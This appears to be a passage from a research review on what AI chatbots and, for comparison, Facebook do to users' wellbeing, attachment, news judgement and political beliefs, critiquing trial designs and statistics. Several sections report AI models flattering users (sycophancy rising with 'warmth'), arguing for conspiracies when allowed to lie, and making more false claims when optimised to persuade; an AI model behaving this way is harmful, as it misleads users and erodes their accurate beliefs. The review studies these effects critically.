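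Attachment showed the opposite effect. Each week, the researchers asked people how sad they felt that their conversations were over. Those with warm models scored 6 points higher on average, and the gap widened over the month. Sadness rose in all groups, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. They were also about to lose a paid job, but that was true in every group, so it can't easily explain the gap. People with warm models also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

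About 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less while feeling sadder to leave it, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one. I would treat this as an early sign at most, because sadness at leaving was measured by only four weekly answers to one question, and with so few answers some people will be misclassified by chance.

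None of this detectably affected people's well-being. The difference in emotional health between warm and cold models was 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. For social health it was 0.04 SD, with a margin of 0.06. With around 1,450 people completing the trial on the warm and cold settings, comparing only final scores would give a margin of about 0.10 SD. The researchers roughly halved this by measuring everyone before the trial and adjusting for those scores, which removes much of the variation already present between people. A trial of reasoning could do the same by testing people on the first day, and would then need far fewer people to detect a small loss.

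In one comparison, people who spent the month discussing personal matters ended it with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations did no harm but were a worse use of the time, since the policy group seemed to improve relative to people who had only one session. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them. They also report the improvement as 0.09 SD with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. An estimate normally sits in the middle of its interval, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

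The closest result to an effect on people's beliefs was about AI itself. After a month with a warm model, people were 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious. People who had a single session showed no detectable effect. Kirk and colleagues infer that changing this belief takes repeated conversations. But the single-session group answered a month after its conversation, while the others answered on the day of their last one, so one session may have the same effect, which then fades.

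### What the dose comparison leaves out

A person's score at the end of such a trial is, roughly, a sum:

score = S + U + C(λ)

S is the score a participant would have had without the chatbot, U is the effect of talking to any chatbot for a month, and C(λ) is the effect of the chatbot's character at dose λ. Random assignment makes S about equal across the groups, and the shared schedule makes U about equal. Subtracting one group's average from another's therefore removes both and leaves only the difference in the effect of character. The effects of novelty, payment and the daily questionnaires cancel in the same way.

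This helps a developer that has already decided to offer an assistant and is choosing its manner. But U has also disappeared, and we need U to know whether assistants do harm at all. A result of 0.00 SD for character is compatible with a chatbot that makes everybody slightly worse off, whatever its manner.

The "character" varied in the trial also included sycophancy as well as warmth. When Kirk and colleagues gave the model a standard sycophancy test, its score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, though the trial itself only used values between −1 and 1. People who got a warmer model therefore also got a more flattering one, and we can't tell from the trial which of the two qualities they became attached to. Separating the two would require a second steering vector for flattery alone, and a group of participants for each combination of warmth and flattery.

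### Twelve conversations about the news

The remaining trial comes closest to the case of a user who asks an assistant about the news every evening. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested 67 people in three sessions, at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each session, people first judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fabricated. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which searched the web and argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

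People were about 21 percentage points more accurate after talking to the chatbot. But when they judged new items alone at the end of each session, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week four than in the first session. The researchers warn that AI may make people worse at spotting misinformation in the long run.

The study had no comparison group. Everyone used the chatbot in every session, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed over the month. By the third session, people may have been bored or in a hurry to be paid. The study used only 49 items across all sessions, and the last ones may have been harder. Accuracy fell steeply on fabricated items but hardly changed on real ones, which is evidence against boredom as the explanation, since careless guessing should lower both. But a few especially convincing fakes in the last session would produce the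 same pattern.

A comparison group would judge the same items on the same days without ever seeing the chatbot. The estimate would then be

effect = (change in the chatbot group) − (change in the comparison group)

If a comparison group had also fallen by 9 points, for example, the chatbot's share of the loss would be about 6 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of 67 people. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they need such a group to explain the decline.

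A 9-point drop in accuracy can evidently happen without any AI. The experiment with Althea, the fact-checking assistant, did have a comparison group, which read unrelated news and never used the assistant. When Churina and colleagues asked that group to judge the same claims again after ten days, its accuracy fell from 58.2% to 49.3%. Rani and colleagues found their drop on new items, so the causes may differ. The Althea experiment also found no loss among its users on new claims, although a single session with a follow-up ten days later is a much weaker test than a month of sessions.

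Rani and colleagues also measured how well people did at the start of each session, before they had talked to the chatbot that day. This is a better measure of lasting change than the one they emphasise. Scores on it fell by 6.8 points between the first and last sessions, with a margin of error from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. Most of the larger drop therefore appeared straight after using the chatbot and may have worn off by the next session, as the researchers suggest. The title's claim that people gained no lasting skill is fair, but the evidence that they lost skill is weak.

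The analysis of the conversations again shows how behaviour that wasn't randomly assigned can produce misleading correlations. When the chatbot asked a person guiding questions, that person tended to be better at spotting fakes alone afterwards (correlation 0.29). The same questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with how accurate people were before they talked to the chatbot in each session, so the first correlation doesn't establish that an assistant should ask instead of tell. The stronger correlation could partly reflect learning carried over from earlier sessions, or people who reason well may give a chatbot more to ask about. Participants' written comments don't settle whether the questions helped, since the paper uses similar remarks from the same participant to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

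### Trials with a group that didn't get the chatbot

A much larger trial in 2026 did include people who weren't asked to use a chatbot. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers in CESifo, an economics network based in Munich, followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days. Half had personal conversations with AI chatbots and the rest went about their days as normal. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but reported more loneliness at the end.

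This trial compared chatbot conversations with ordinary life, so it provides better evidence of harm than the link with heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial. If nearly everyone finished, it was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.05 SD, so the increase could be real but very small. The trial tested the effect of adding assigned personal conversations to people's lives, and we can't assume the same effect on someone who asks a chatbot for recipes or news.

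Smaller trials have used other comparisons. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games, for at least ten minutes on most days. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups, though the chatbot users felt more desire to connect with others after one week and after two. This doesn't contradict the French result, because a trial of 183 people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger. People also play word games alone on a screen, so if chatbots make people lonely by replacing time with friends, word games might do the same, and the comparison would miss the effect.

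Other studies ran longer. In the five-week *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 89 people used commercial assistants for emotional conversations while 60 continued their usual internet and AI use. The six-week study *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) varied only how empathetic a fitness-coaching chatbot was, and found that people trusted the empathetic version more and tended to walk more with it. PsyPost describes a study of the companion app Replika, with follow-ups after one, three and five months, that found users were less lonely than a comparison group. None of these studies measured how well people reason without help.

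As more people use assistants every day, a control group that carries on as normal becomes less like a group without AI. Researchers would need an abstinence group instead. They could randomly choose half of a sample of daily users, pay them to give up assistants for two months, and then give everyone the same unaided test. If those who stopped did better, current use is probably lowering people's unaided performance. A null result would be harder to interpret, because a skill that faded over two years may not return that quickly.

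### Dropout, payment and a product that keeps changing

Of 2,539 people who enrolled in the MIT and OpenAI trial, 981 finished. In the four-week British trial, 1,820 of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation finished, and dropout was similar in every group. Rani and colleagues recruited 105 people, lost 28 and excluded ten more for failing attention checks. In the year-long survey by Folk and Dunn, according to PsyPost, 979 of 2,149 people completed all four rounds.

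If one version of a chatbot drives away the people it upsets, it will look harmless in the results from those who remain. Even when all groups lose the same share of people, those who left may have fared differently from those who stayed. Suppose the chatbot had no effect on people who finished but harmed those who left by 0.5 SD. The average harm would be about 0.05 SD in the British trial and 0.3 SD in the MIT and OpenAI trial, yet both published results would be zero. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since many people probably left out of boredom and some may never have started. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by paying people who have stopped using the chatbot to take the final test.

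Payment keeps people in a trial when they might otherwise stop using the chatbot. Fang and colleagues paid $100 for completing the study, and Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour with bonuses for finished weeks. In ordinary life, a person who finds a chatbot dull or upsetting can stop, so results from paid participants may overstate the harm to casual users. They probably understate the harm to keen users. Everyone in the British trial had one short conversation per weekday, whatever the model's manner. This fixed schedule made the comparison clean, but it also meant that a warm model could not draw anyone into talking for three hours a night. If warmth does harm by increasing use, the trial could not have detected that harm.

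Novelty can also make short trials overestimate some effects and underestimate others. The appeal of warm models faded within weeks, so a shorter trial would have exaggerated it. But reliance may take time to build. In the news study, the share of people's messages that agreed with the chatbot rose from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last.

How much a month-long trial can tell us about a year of use depends on how fast the effect develops. Suppose it follows the curve that Google found for people learning to ignore advertisements, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. If the rate k is 0.1 per day, 94% of the final effect is present after 28 days, so a trial that rules out an effect above 0.05 SD at that point also rules out a final effect much larger than that. If k is 0.01 per day, only 24% is present, and the same trial result would be compatible with a final effect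 of 0.2 SD. We don't know k for reasoning skills. Researchers could estimate it by testing people several times during a trial instead of only at the end, though they would need a long trial to distinguish a slow change from no change.

The product may also change during the trial. Kirk and colleagues ran their studies between 4 April and 25 June 2025, and OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update during that time. If the researchers had used ChatGPT, everyone taking part while the update was live could have been exposed to unplanned flattery. They avoided this by using a downloaded model that nobody else could alter. However, their model was much smaller than the leading ones even then, and many people now use far more capable assistants.

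The dose scale partly addresses this problem. A developer could score a new model for relationship-seeking and use the curve to predict how attached users will become, without repeating the month-long trial. But the curve comes from one model, so someone would first have to test whether two quite different models with the same score have the same effect on users.

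## What assistants do to people's factual and political beliefs

Most of the month-long trials measured moods and attachments. Studies of how assistants affect beliefs have mostly used single conversations, sometimes with follow-up questions a month or two later. Before asking whether these conversations make people agree more or less about facts, we need to know what a loss of that agreement would look like.

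### Three forms of loss

People could lose shared factual ground in three ways that researchers can measure. More people could believe false things, which would lower their scores on a quiz about settled facts. Groups with different values, such as supporters of rival parties, could disagree more about the facts, which would widen the gap between their quiz answers. Or people could rely on fewer independent sources, meaning sources that don't share each other's mistakes. Researchers couldn't detect this with a quiz, so they would have to trace where people get their answers.

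These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose nine newspapers divide a town's readers equally, and each paper independently gets one yes-or-no question in ten wrong. Then everyone switches to a single assistant that gets one in twenty wrong.

| | Nine newspapers | One assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the average person gets wrong | 10% | 5% |
| Questions on which people with different papers disagree | 18% | 0% |
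| Independent sources | 9 | 1 |
| Questions most of the town gets wrong | about 0.1% | 5% |

Individually, people in the town are now better informed, and they agree about everything. But the majority used to be wrong on about one question in 1,100 and is now wrong on one in 20, and nobody has a neighbour who has read something different. The assistant is a clear improvement for private decisions, such as which medicine to buy. It may not be for a referendum, because the newspapers' mistakes mostly cancelled out in the vote, while everyone now shares the assistant's mistakes.

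Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a more elaborate version in which the assistant also learns from its users. In each round, a person's belief changes as follows:

new belief = (1 − β) × (average belief of the people they listen to) + β × (assistant's answer)

Here β is how much the person relies on the assistant, whose answer is a running average of what people already believe. Everyone eventually agrees with or without the assistant, so the important measure is how far their shared belief is from the average of all the information they started with.

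An assistant that updates quickly mostly repeats beliefs it helped to create. With such an assistant, no range of weights on different groups' data reliably improves on having no assistant across all the societies in the model. Separate assistants for different communities or topics do improve on having none, and replacing them with one global assistant makes people worse informed on at least one topic.

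The model probably exaggerates how long a common error would last, because each person in it receives one piece of information at the start and no new evidence arrives. In reality, journalists keep investigating, and an assistant can look up what they find. But there is still a danger of lasting error if fewer people pay for the journalism.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

The strongest evidence that an assistant can reduce false beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each account into a statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned the believers to discuss either their theory or an unrelated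 topic with the model. In conversations about the theory, the model had the person's reasons and was instructed to argue against the belief. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes.

In the first of two studies, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the comparison group. About 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group. The researchers found no significant rebound after ten days or two months. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the difference would have been 12.7 points. In the second study, the immediate effect was 12.3 points.

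Those figures come from the original *Science* article, which later needed correction. In 2026, the journal published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the article and its code applied different rules for excluding participants, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from the 2,190 first reported. They still find that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained after two months.

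Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks sound, even if some of the numbers change.

*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. Conversations in which an AI checked their claims made the participants less confident in those claims, compared with an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Since Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to believe in this fraud, reducing that belief should bring the parties closer on the facts. The firmest believers changed most, which the researchers find promising, but people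 who give extreme answers once tend to give milder ones the next time even without an intervention.

In all these experiments, the researchers told the model which side to take. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue either for it or against it. When allowed to lie, models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

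In the same experiments, later corrections reversed the damage, and an instruction to give only accurate information made the models much less effective at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. So people's resistance to falsehood doesn't offer much protection, and the developer's choices matter a great deal. A developer can test those choices before launch, because the change in belief appears within minutes.

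### Learning about politics from a chatbot

People ask an assistant for information more often than they debate a conspiracy theory with it. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. When asked separately about their political sources over the previous four weeks, 9% named chatbots and 54% named television.

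The researchers then randomly assigned 1,147 people to investigate political issues with a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. Each person researched two issues chosen at random from climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, and the other two served as a comparison. People rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after their research.

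Chatbots and search both increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones. In the statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 units, and using a chatbot instead of search changed this by only 0.02. The margin of error on that difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. To show that the two methods are equivalent, this interval should lie within the range of differences that researchers consider negligible. It is wider than that range, so the result rules out a large disadvantage for chatbots but not a modest one.

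A second trial, with 1,711 people, compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions instructed to flatter people's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Luettgau and colleagues found no difference in what people believed afterwards, but opposite effects on different people could have cancelled out in the average. Arguing for a random side could persuade some people that a claim is true and others that it is false, and flattery could push believers and doubters further apart.

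Two American survey experiments agree with the main result. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google Search or no help, and asked them about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users.

None of these experiments measured how chatbots affect people's use of independent sources. Someone who searches may open three newspapers and notice that they disagree, while someone who asks a chatbot may read one summary, yet both can score equally well on a quiz that afternoon. The British chatbot users also finished their research about 10% faster on average, which gives people a good reason to switch from search to chatbots.

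### Persuasion and accuracy

Two large sets of experiments measured how far an assistant can move people's political opinions when someone instructs it to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model for about nine minutes. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

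The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports similar persistence, with about a third of the persuasive effect remaining more than a month later. Its four experiments concerned presidential elections in the United States and Poland, a Canadian federal election and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

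These changes in opinion faded faster than the changes in conspiracy beliefs. Perhaps a specific rebuttal of a factual claim is easier to remember than a general case for a policy, but the experiments used different people and different models, so we can't tell why from their results.

How much of the effect lasts a month matters more if people have many such conversations. Suppose somebody has one a month, each shifting their view 9.4 points in the same direction, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The total effect would level off at about 16 points. This assumes that later conversations are as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful, and neither set of experiments tested repeated persuasion.

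Hackenburg and colleagues also studied what makes a model persuasive. Giving the models personal information about users added less than half a point of persuasion, though many people worry that assistants will tailor their arguments to each user. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points.

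The more claims the models made, the less accurate those claims tended to be. When GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be wrong. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation in the experiments.

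The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A developer might therefore make a model more accurate without making it less convincing. This would reduce false beliefs, but the model would still influence people. Accurate claims can still "mislead by omission", as David Rand, a senior researcher on both projects, says in AIhub's account of the two papers, and a fact-checker who marked each claim separately would not detect the omission.

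Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger difference than they would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. They attribute it to the later stages of training. The share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower in the newer version. An ordinary update can evidently change a model's influence on opinion considerably. Anyone deciding on a launch could measure that influence beforehand by having paid volunteers talk with the model for ten minutes.

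*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that chatbots made less accurate factual claims when they supported right-wing positions. If this holds in ordinary use, conservatives who ask for arguments for their own side will receive more misinformation than progressives who do the same, which could widen the factual gap between them.

Assistants may be able to persuade people better than any campaigner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. But experiments pay participants to sit through arguments that they could walk away from in ordinary use. Nature Asia points out that participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

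Records of real conversations suggest that arguments of this kind are a small part of political use. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 89.5% of users' political messages involve seeking information, writing or processing documents. People ask about taxes, courts and public services, and often want help with paperwork. A nine-minute political argument is therefore a poor model of daily use, but it is still relevant because, if factual claims are what persuade people, an assistant could influence them just by choosing which facts to include in an answer.

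### How often the answers are wrong

The best-known audit of assistants' news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, which builds on earlier work by the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports that the assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time.

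The 45% figure includes answers with poor sourcing as well as answers with factual errors. Particle.news' *AI Assistants Misstate Nearly Half of News Summaries, BBC/EBU Audit Finds* reports that, of more than 3,000 answers, 31% had serious problems with sources and 20% had major errors of accuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the others. The journalists work for organisations that compete with assistants for the public's attention, which may have made them strict about missing credits. Bad citations still matter for shared facts, because readers need correct ones to check an answer elsewhere.

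Later audits have tested newer models. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions based on the same day's BBC reporting (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Such questions leave less to a grader's judgement, and anyone could repeat the test with each new model. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

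Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots with practical questions about voting. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for NPR. The share was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the testers say they got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

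Differences between chatbots matter for disagreement about facts, even though a wrong registration deadline is not a diffuse harm. If one group mostly uses one assistant and another group uses a different one, their beliefs could diverge even if neither assistant tailors its answers to anyone.

The British finding that people learn as much from chatbots as from search could be true despite these error rates. The trial covered four long-running issues, on which a model has plenty of training material, while the audits asked about current news and elections. Some errors, such as a missing citation, also don't change a reader's factual beliefs. Without the same scoring for search results or newspapers, we can't tell from an audit whether people who switch to an assistant will end up with more false beliefs or fewer.

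### Could the common stock of knowledge run down?

Even accurate answers could damage shared knowledge if the model of knowledge collapse is right. In that model, people who get good personal advice study less and therefore add less to the knowledge that everyone draws on. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to a short equation:

next year's stock = (1 − δ) × this year's stock + λ × effort

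Here δ is the share of general knowledge that goes out of date each year, and λ is how much a unit of human effort adds for everybody. The argument for collapse relies on several premises, some with better evidence than others.

General knowledge and personal advice must be complements, so each is worth more when you have the other. The experiment with patent lawyers fits this premise, because AI helped the later work of senior lawyers but not juniors. A study of customer-support staff that Kallel and El Louadi cite suggests the opposite, because the less experienced workers gained most from AI. Perhaps those workers already had all the general knowledge their job required.

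Another premise of the model is that people add to shared knowledge as a by-product of their private effort. The Stone Center's summary of the model, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), gives the example of a programmer who fixes a rare bug and posts the solution on Stack Overflow. The premise is plausible in that case, but less so for someone who checks a headline alone at home and perhaps corrects a friend without publishing anything.

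For a collapse to occur, the stock of knowledge must also need regular renewal. The Stone Center points out that new diseases appear and treatments change. Programming advice also dates quickly, but basic arithmetic hardly dates at all, so a collapse could occur in one field and not in another.

The model's crucial premise is that people sharply reduce their effort when AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. But the programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi think this would refute the model's central mechanism if it happened widely. Nobody has measured how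 much people's effort changes when AI improves.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that response. Suppose 10% of the stock goes out of date each year and human effort has been just enough to replace it. If effort then falls permanently by a quarter, the stock is only 2.5% lower after one year, which would be easy to miss, but it eventually settles 25% lower.

Now suppose that a smaller stock also discourages effort, so that each 1% lost from the stock reduces effort by a further s%, measured against its original level. The final loss is then:

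final loss = 25% ÷ (1 − s)

Half the stock disappears if s is 0.5, and all of it disappears if s is 0.75. The same initial fall in effort can therefore lead to a moderate loss or a complete collapse, and the early data would look much alike in both cases. In the full model the response is nonlinear, and there can be a tipping point below which the decline continues by itself.

The last premise is that AI adds little general knowledge of its own. This already looks doubtful in some fields. Acemoglu and colleagues, for example, mention AI's role in designing new proteins. Where the premise fails, the model predicts a smaller stock of general knowledge rather than none.

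The most drastic remedy in the model, as the Stone Center describes it, is a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personalised advice, to let the stock of shared knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. The evidence does not justify this remedy, because deliberately giving people worse advice would do immediate harm to prevent a loss that may never occur. Another remedy in the model is to improve how people pool what they learn, for example through public forums and open repositories, which would improve welfare whether or not a collapse is coming.

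### Beliefs over months of ordinary use

The longest follow-ups in these experiments came a month or two after people had talked to a model. None of the studies tracked people's factual beliefs over months of ordinary use, when people choose their own questions and nobody has told the model to persuade them. Rani and colleagues followed people's unaided judgement of news for four weeks, but they assigned the conversations and had no comparison group. Luettgau and colleagues wrote in 2025 that field data linking chatbot use to later attitudes and behaviour "remain extremely sparse".

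Researchers could run a better study by recruiting several thousand people who rarely use assistants and giving a random half a free one-year subscription to one. Every two months, everyone would take a short quiz on recent events without help and list where they had learned the answers. The researchers could then compare the groups on all three forms of shared factual ground. The comparison would still miss effects that spread beyond the subscribers, since subscribers talk to other people and newspapers may lose readers in both groups.

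A change in disagreement between groups would be the hardest effect to detect in the quiz scores. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a change of 0.05 SD in average knowledge takes 12,800 people in total, assuming all the subscribers use the assistant and nobody else does. Detecting a change of the same size in the gap between two equally large parties takes four times as many people, about 51,000, because the researchers must estimate the assistant's effect in each party and then compare the two estimates.

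## Facebook's effects, measured during its spread and in the 2020 election

Spillover, a product's effect on people who don't use it, also complicates research on social media. Researchers have measured Facebook's effects in two main ways. Some compared American colleges that got the site at different times, and others changed or removed it for randomly chosen users around the 2020 presidential election.

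### One college at a time

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it spread from college to college, and students could join only with an email address from a listed college. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges to get Facebook had about 86 users for every 100 undergraduates.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this gradual release to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health. They determined when each of 775 colleges had joined, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which used to list the newest colleges. They then combined these dates with a national health survey that many colleges gave their students, which had collected more than 430,000 responses between 2000 and 2008.

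The researchers compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that got Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Simply comparing mental health at colleges with and without Facebook would have been misleading, because selective colleges tended to get it earlier and students at the earliest ones already reported worse mental health. Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 27% to 30% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 24% to 25% at one still waiting. The rise at the waiting college is taken as what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of Facebook is two percentage points. This estimate is right only if the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

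Nobody can observe what would have happened without Facebook, but the researchers could check whether trends at the colleges already differed before it arrived. They also compared students at the same college and in the same survey round who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time.

The study found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to the number with depression rising from 25 to about 27 in every hundred. The effect grew with exposure over the two and a half years the researchers could follow. It was larger among students who lived off campus and were more likely to miss social events, which fits the researchers' explanation that Facebook made people compare themselves unfavourably with their peers.

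The estimate applies to a much simpler Facebook than today's. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) notes that the early site had no content feed and no general photo sharing. The study measured mental health, so it doesn't show whether Facebook weakened anyone's reasoning. An AI assistant is also too different for the estimate to apply to it, so the study's method is more useful here than its result.

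### A survey that was already running

By the time the study came out in November 2022, more than 18 years after the Harvard launch, over half the world's population had a social media account. The last survey responses in the study date from spring 2008, so the evidence existed for 14 years before anyone published this analysis. Most of the delay was therefore not spent waiting for the harm to develop.

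Facebook staggered its release because it was short of servers, wanted to seem exclusive and preferred members who already knew one another, not because it was running an experiment. The release left usable evidence because college health professionals had developed a survey for their own purposes in 1998 and kept its questions the same from 2000 to 2008. The survey didn't ask about social media, but if it had started in 2006, researchers would have had no data from before Facebook to compare with.

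The survey didn't measure reasoning or knowledge of public affairs either, so it can't show whether Facebook affected them. Its closest measure was students' beliefs about their peers. Facebook's arrival changed those beliefs about alcohol use but not about other drug use, which fits what people posted at the time.

A developer that wanted to produce similar evidence would have to release its assistant one place at a time, in places where someone already tests the relevant ability every year. An ordinary staged rollout instead picks accounts at random from everywhere and may reach all of them within days. The last places would also have to wait long enough for a slow effect to appear in the first. The vast majority of American colleges had Facebook by the end of 2005, so the comparison with colleges still without it lasted less than two years.

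### Paid to leave, or given a different feed

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The research team, which included staff of Meta, the owner of both platforms, offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day. The others got $25 to stay off for one week, so that everyone was paid to leave. In effect, the experiment compares five weeks with the platform and five weeks without it.

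People who left Facebook knew less about the news. They were 0.098 SD worse at telling recent events from invented ones, a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. But they may have believed fewer falsehoods. They were 0.042 SD better at telling true stories from misinformation and less likely to believe, for example, that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. The 0.042 SD improvement did not meet the significance threshold that the researchers had set beforehand to account for their many tests.

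If both effects are real, Facebook was spreading shared knowledge and damaging it at the same time. A single score would not show both effects. Leaving Facebook lowered scores on the study's overall knowledge index by only 0.033 SD, which could easily be chance.

Affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other) fell by 0.031 SD among those who left Facebook. The margin of error runs from about zero to 0.062, and this result isn't significant either after the correction for multiple tests. Disagreement about political issues didn't change detectably, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 0.04 SD in either direction.

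These effects are small, but the polarisation that people want to explain has also grown slowly. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. An effect of 0.031 SD would match about 18 months of that growth, and the experiment was barely large enough to detect an effect that size.

The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and about one in 530 ended up in the main analysis. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users in race, party, education and activity, but this can't correct for whatever makes a person willing to give up Facebook for $150.

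A second experiment left people on the platforms but changed their feeds. An algorithm normally chooses the order of posts. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, showed a random group the newest posts first for three months from 24 September 2020. More than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users took part. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources was about 69% higher. The change had no detectable effect on their political knowledge or polarisation.

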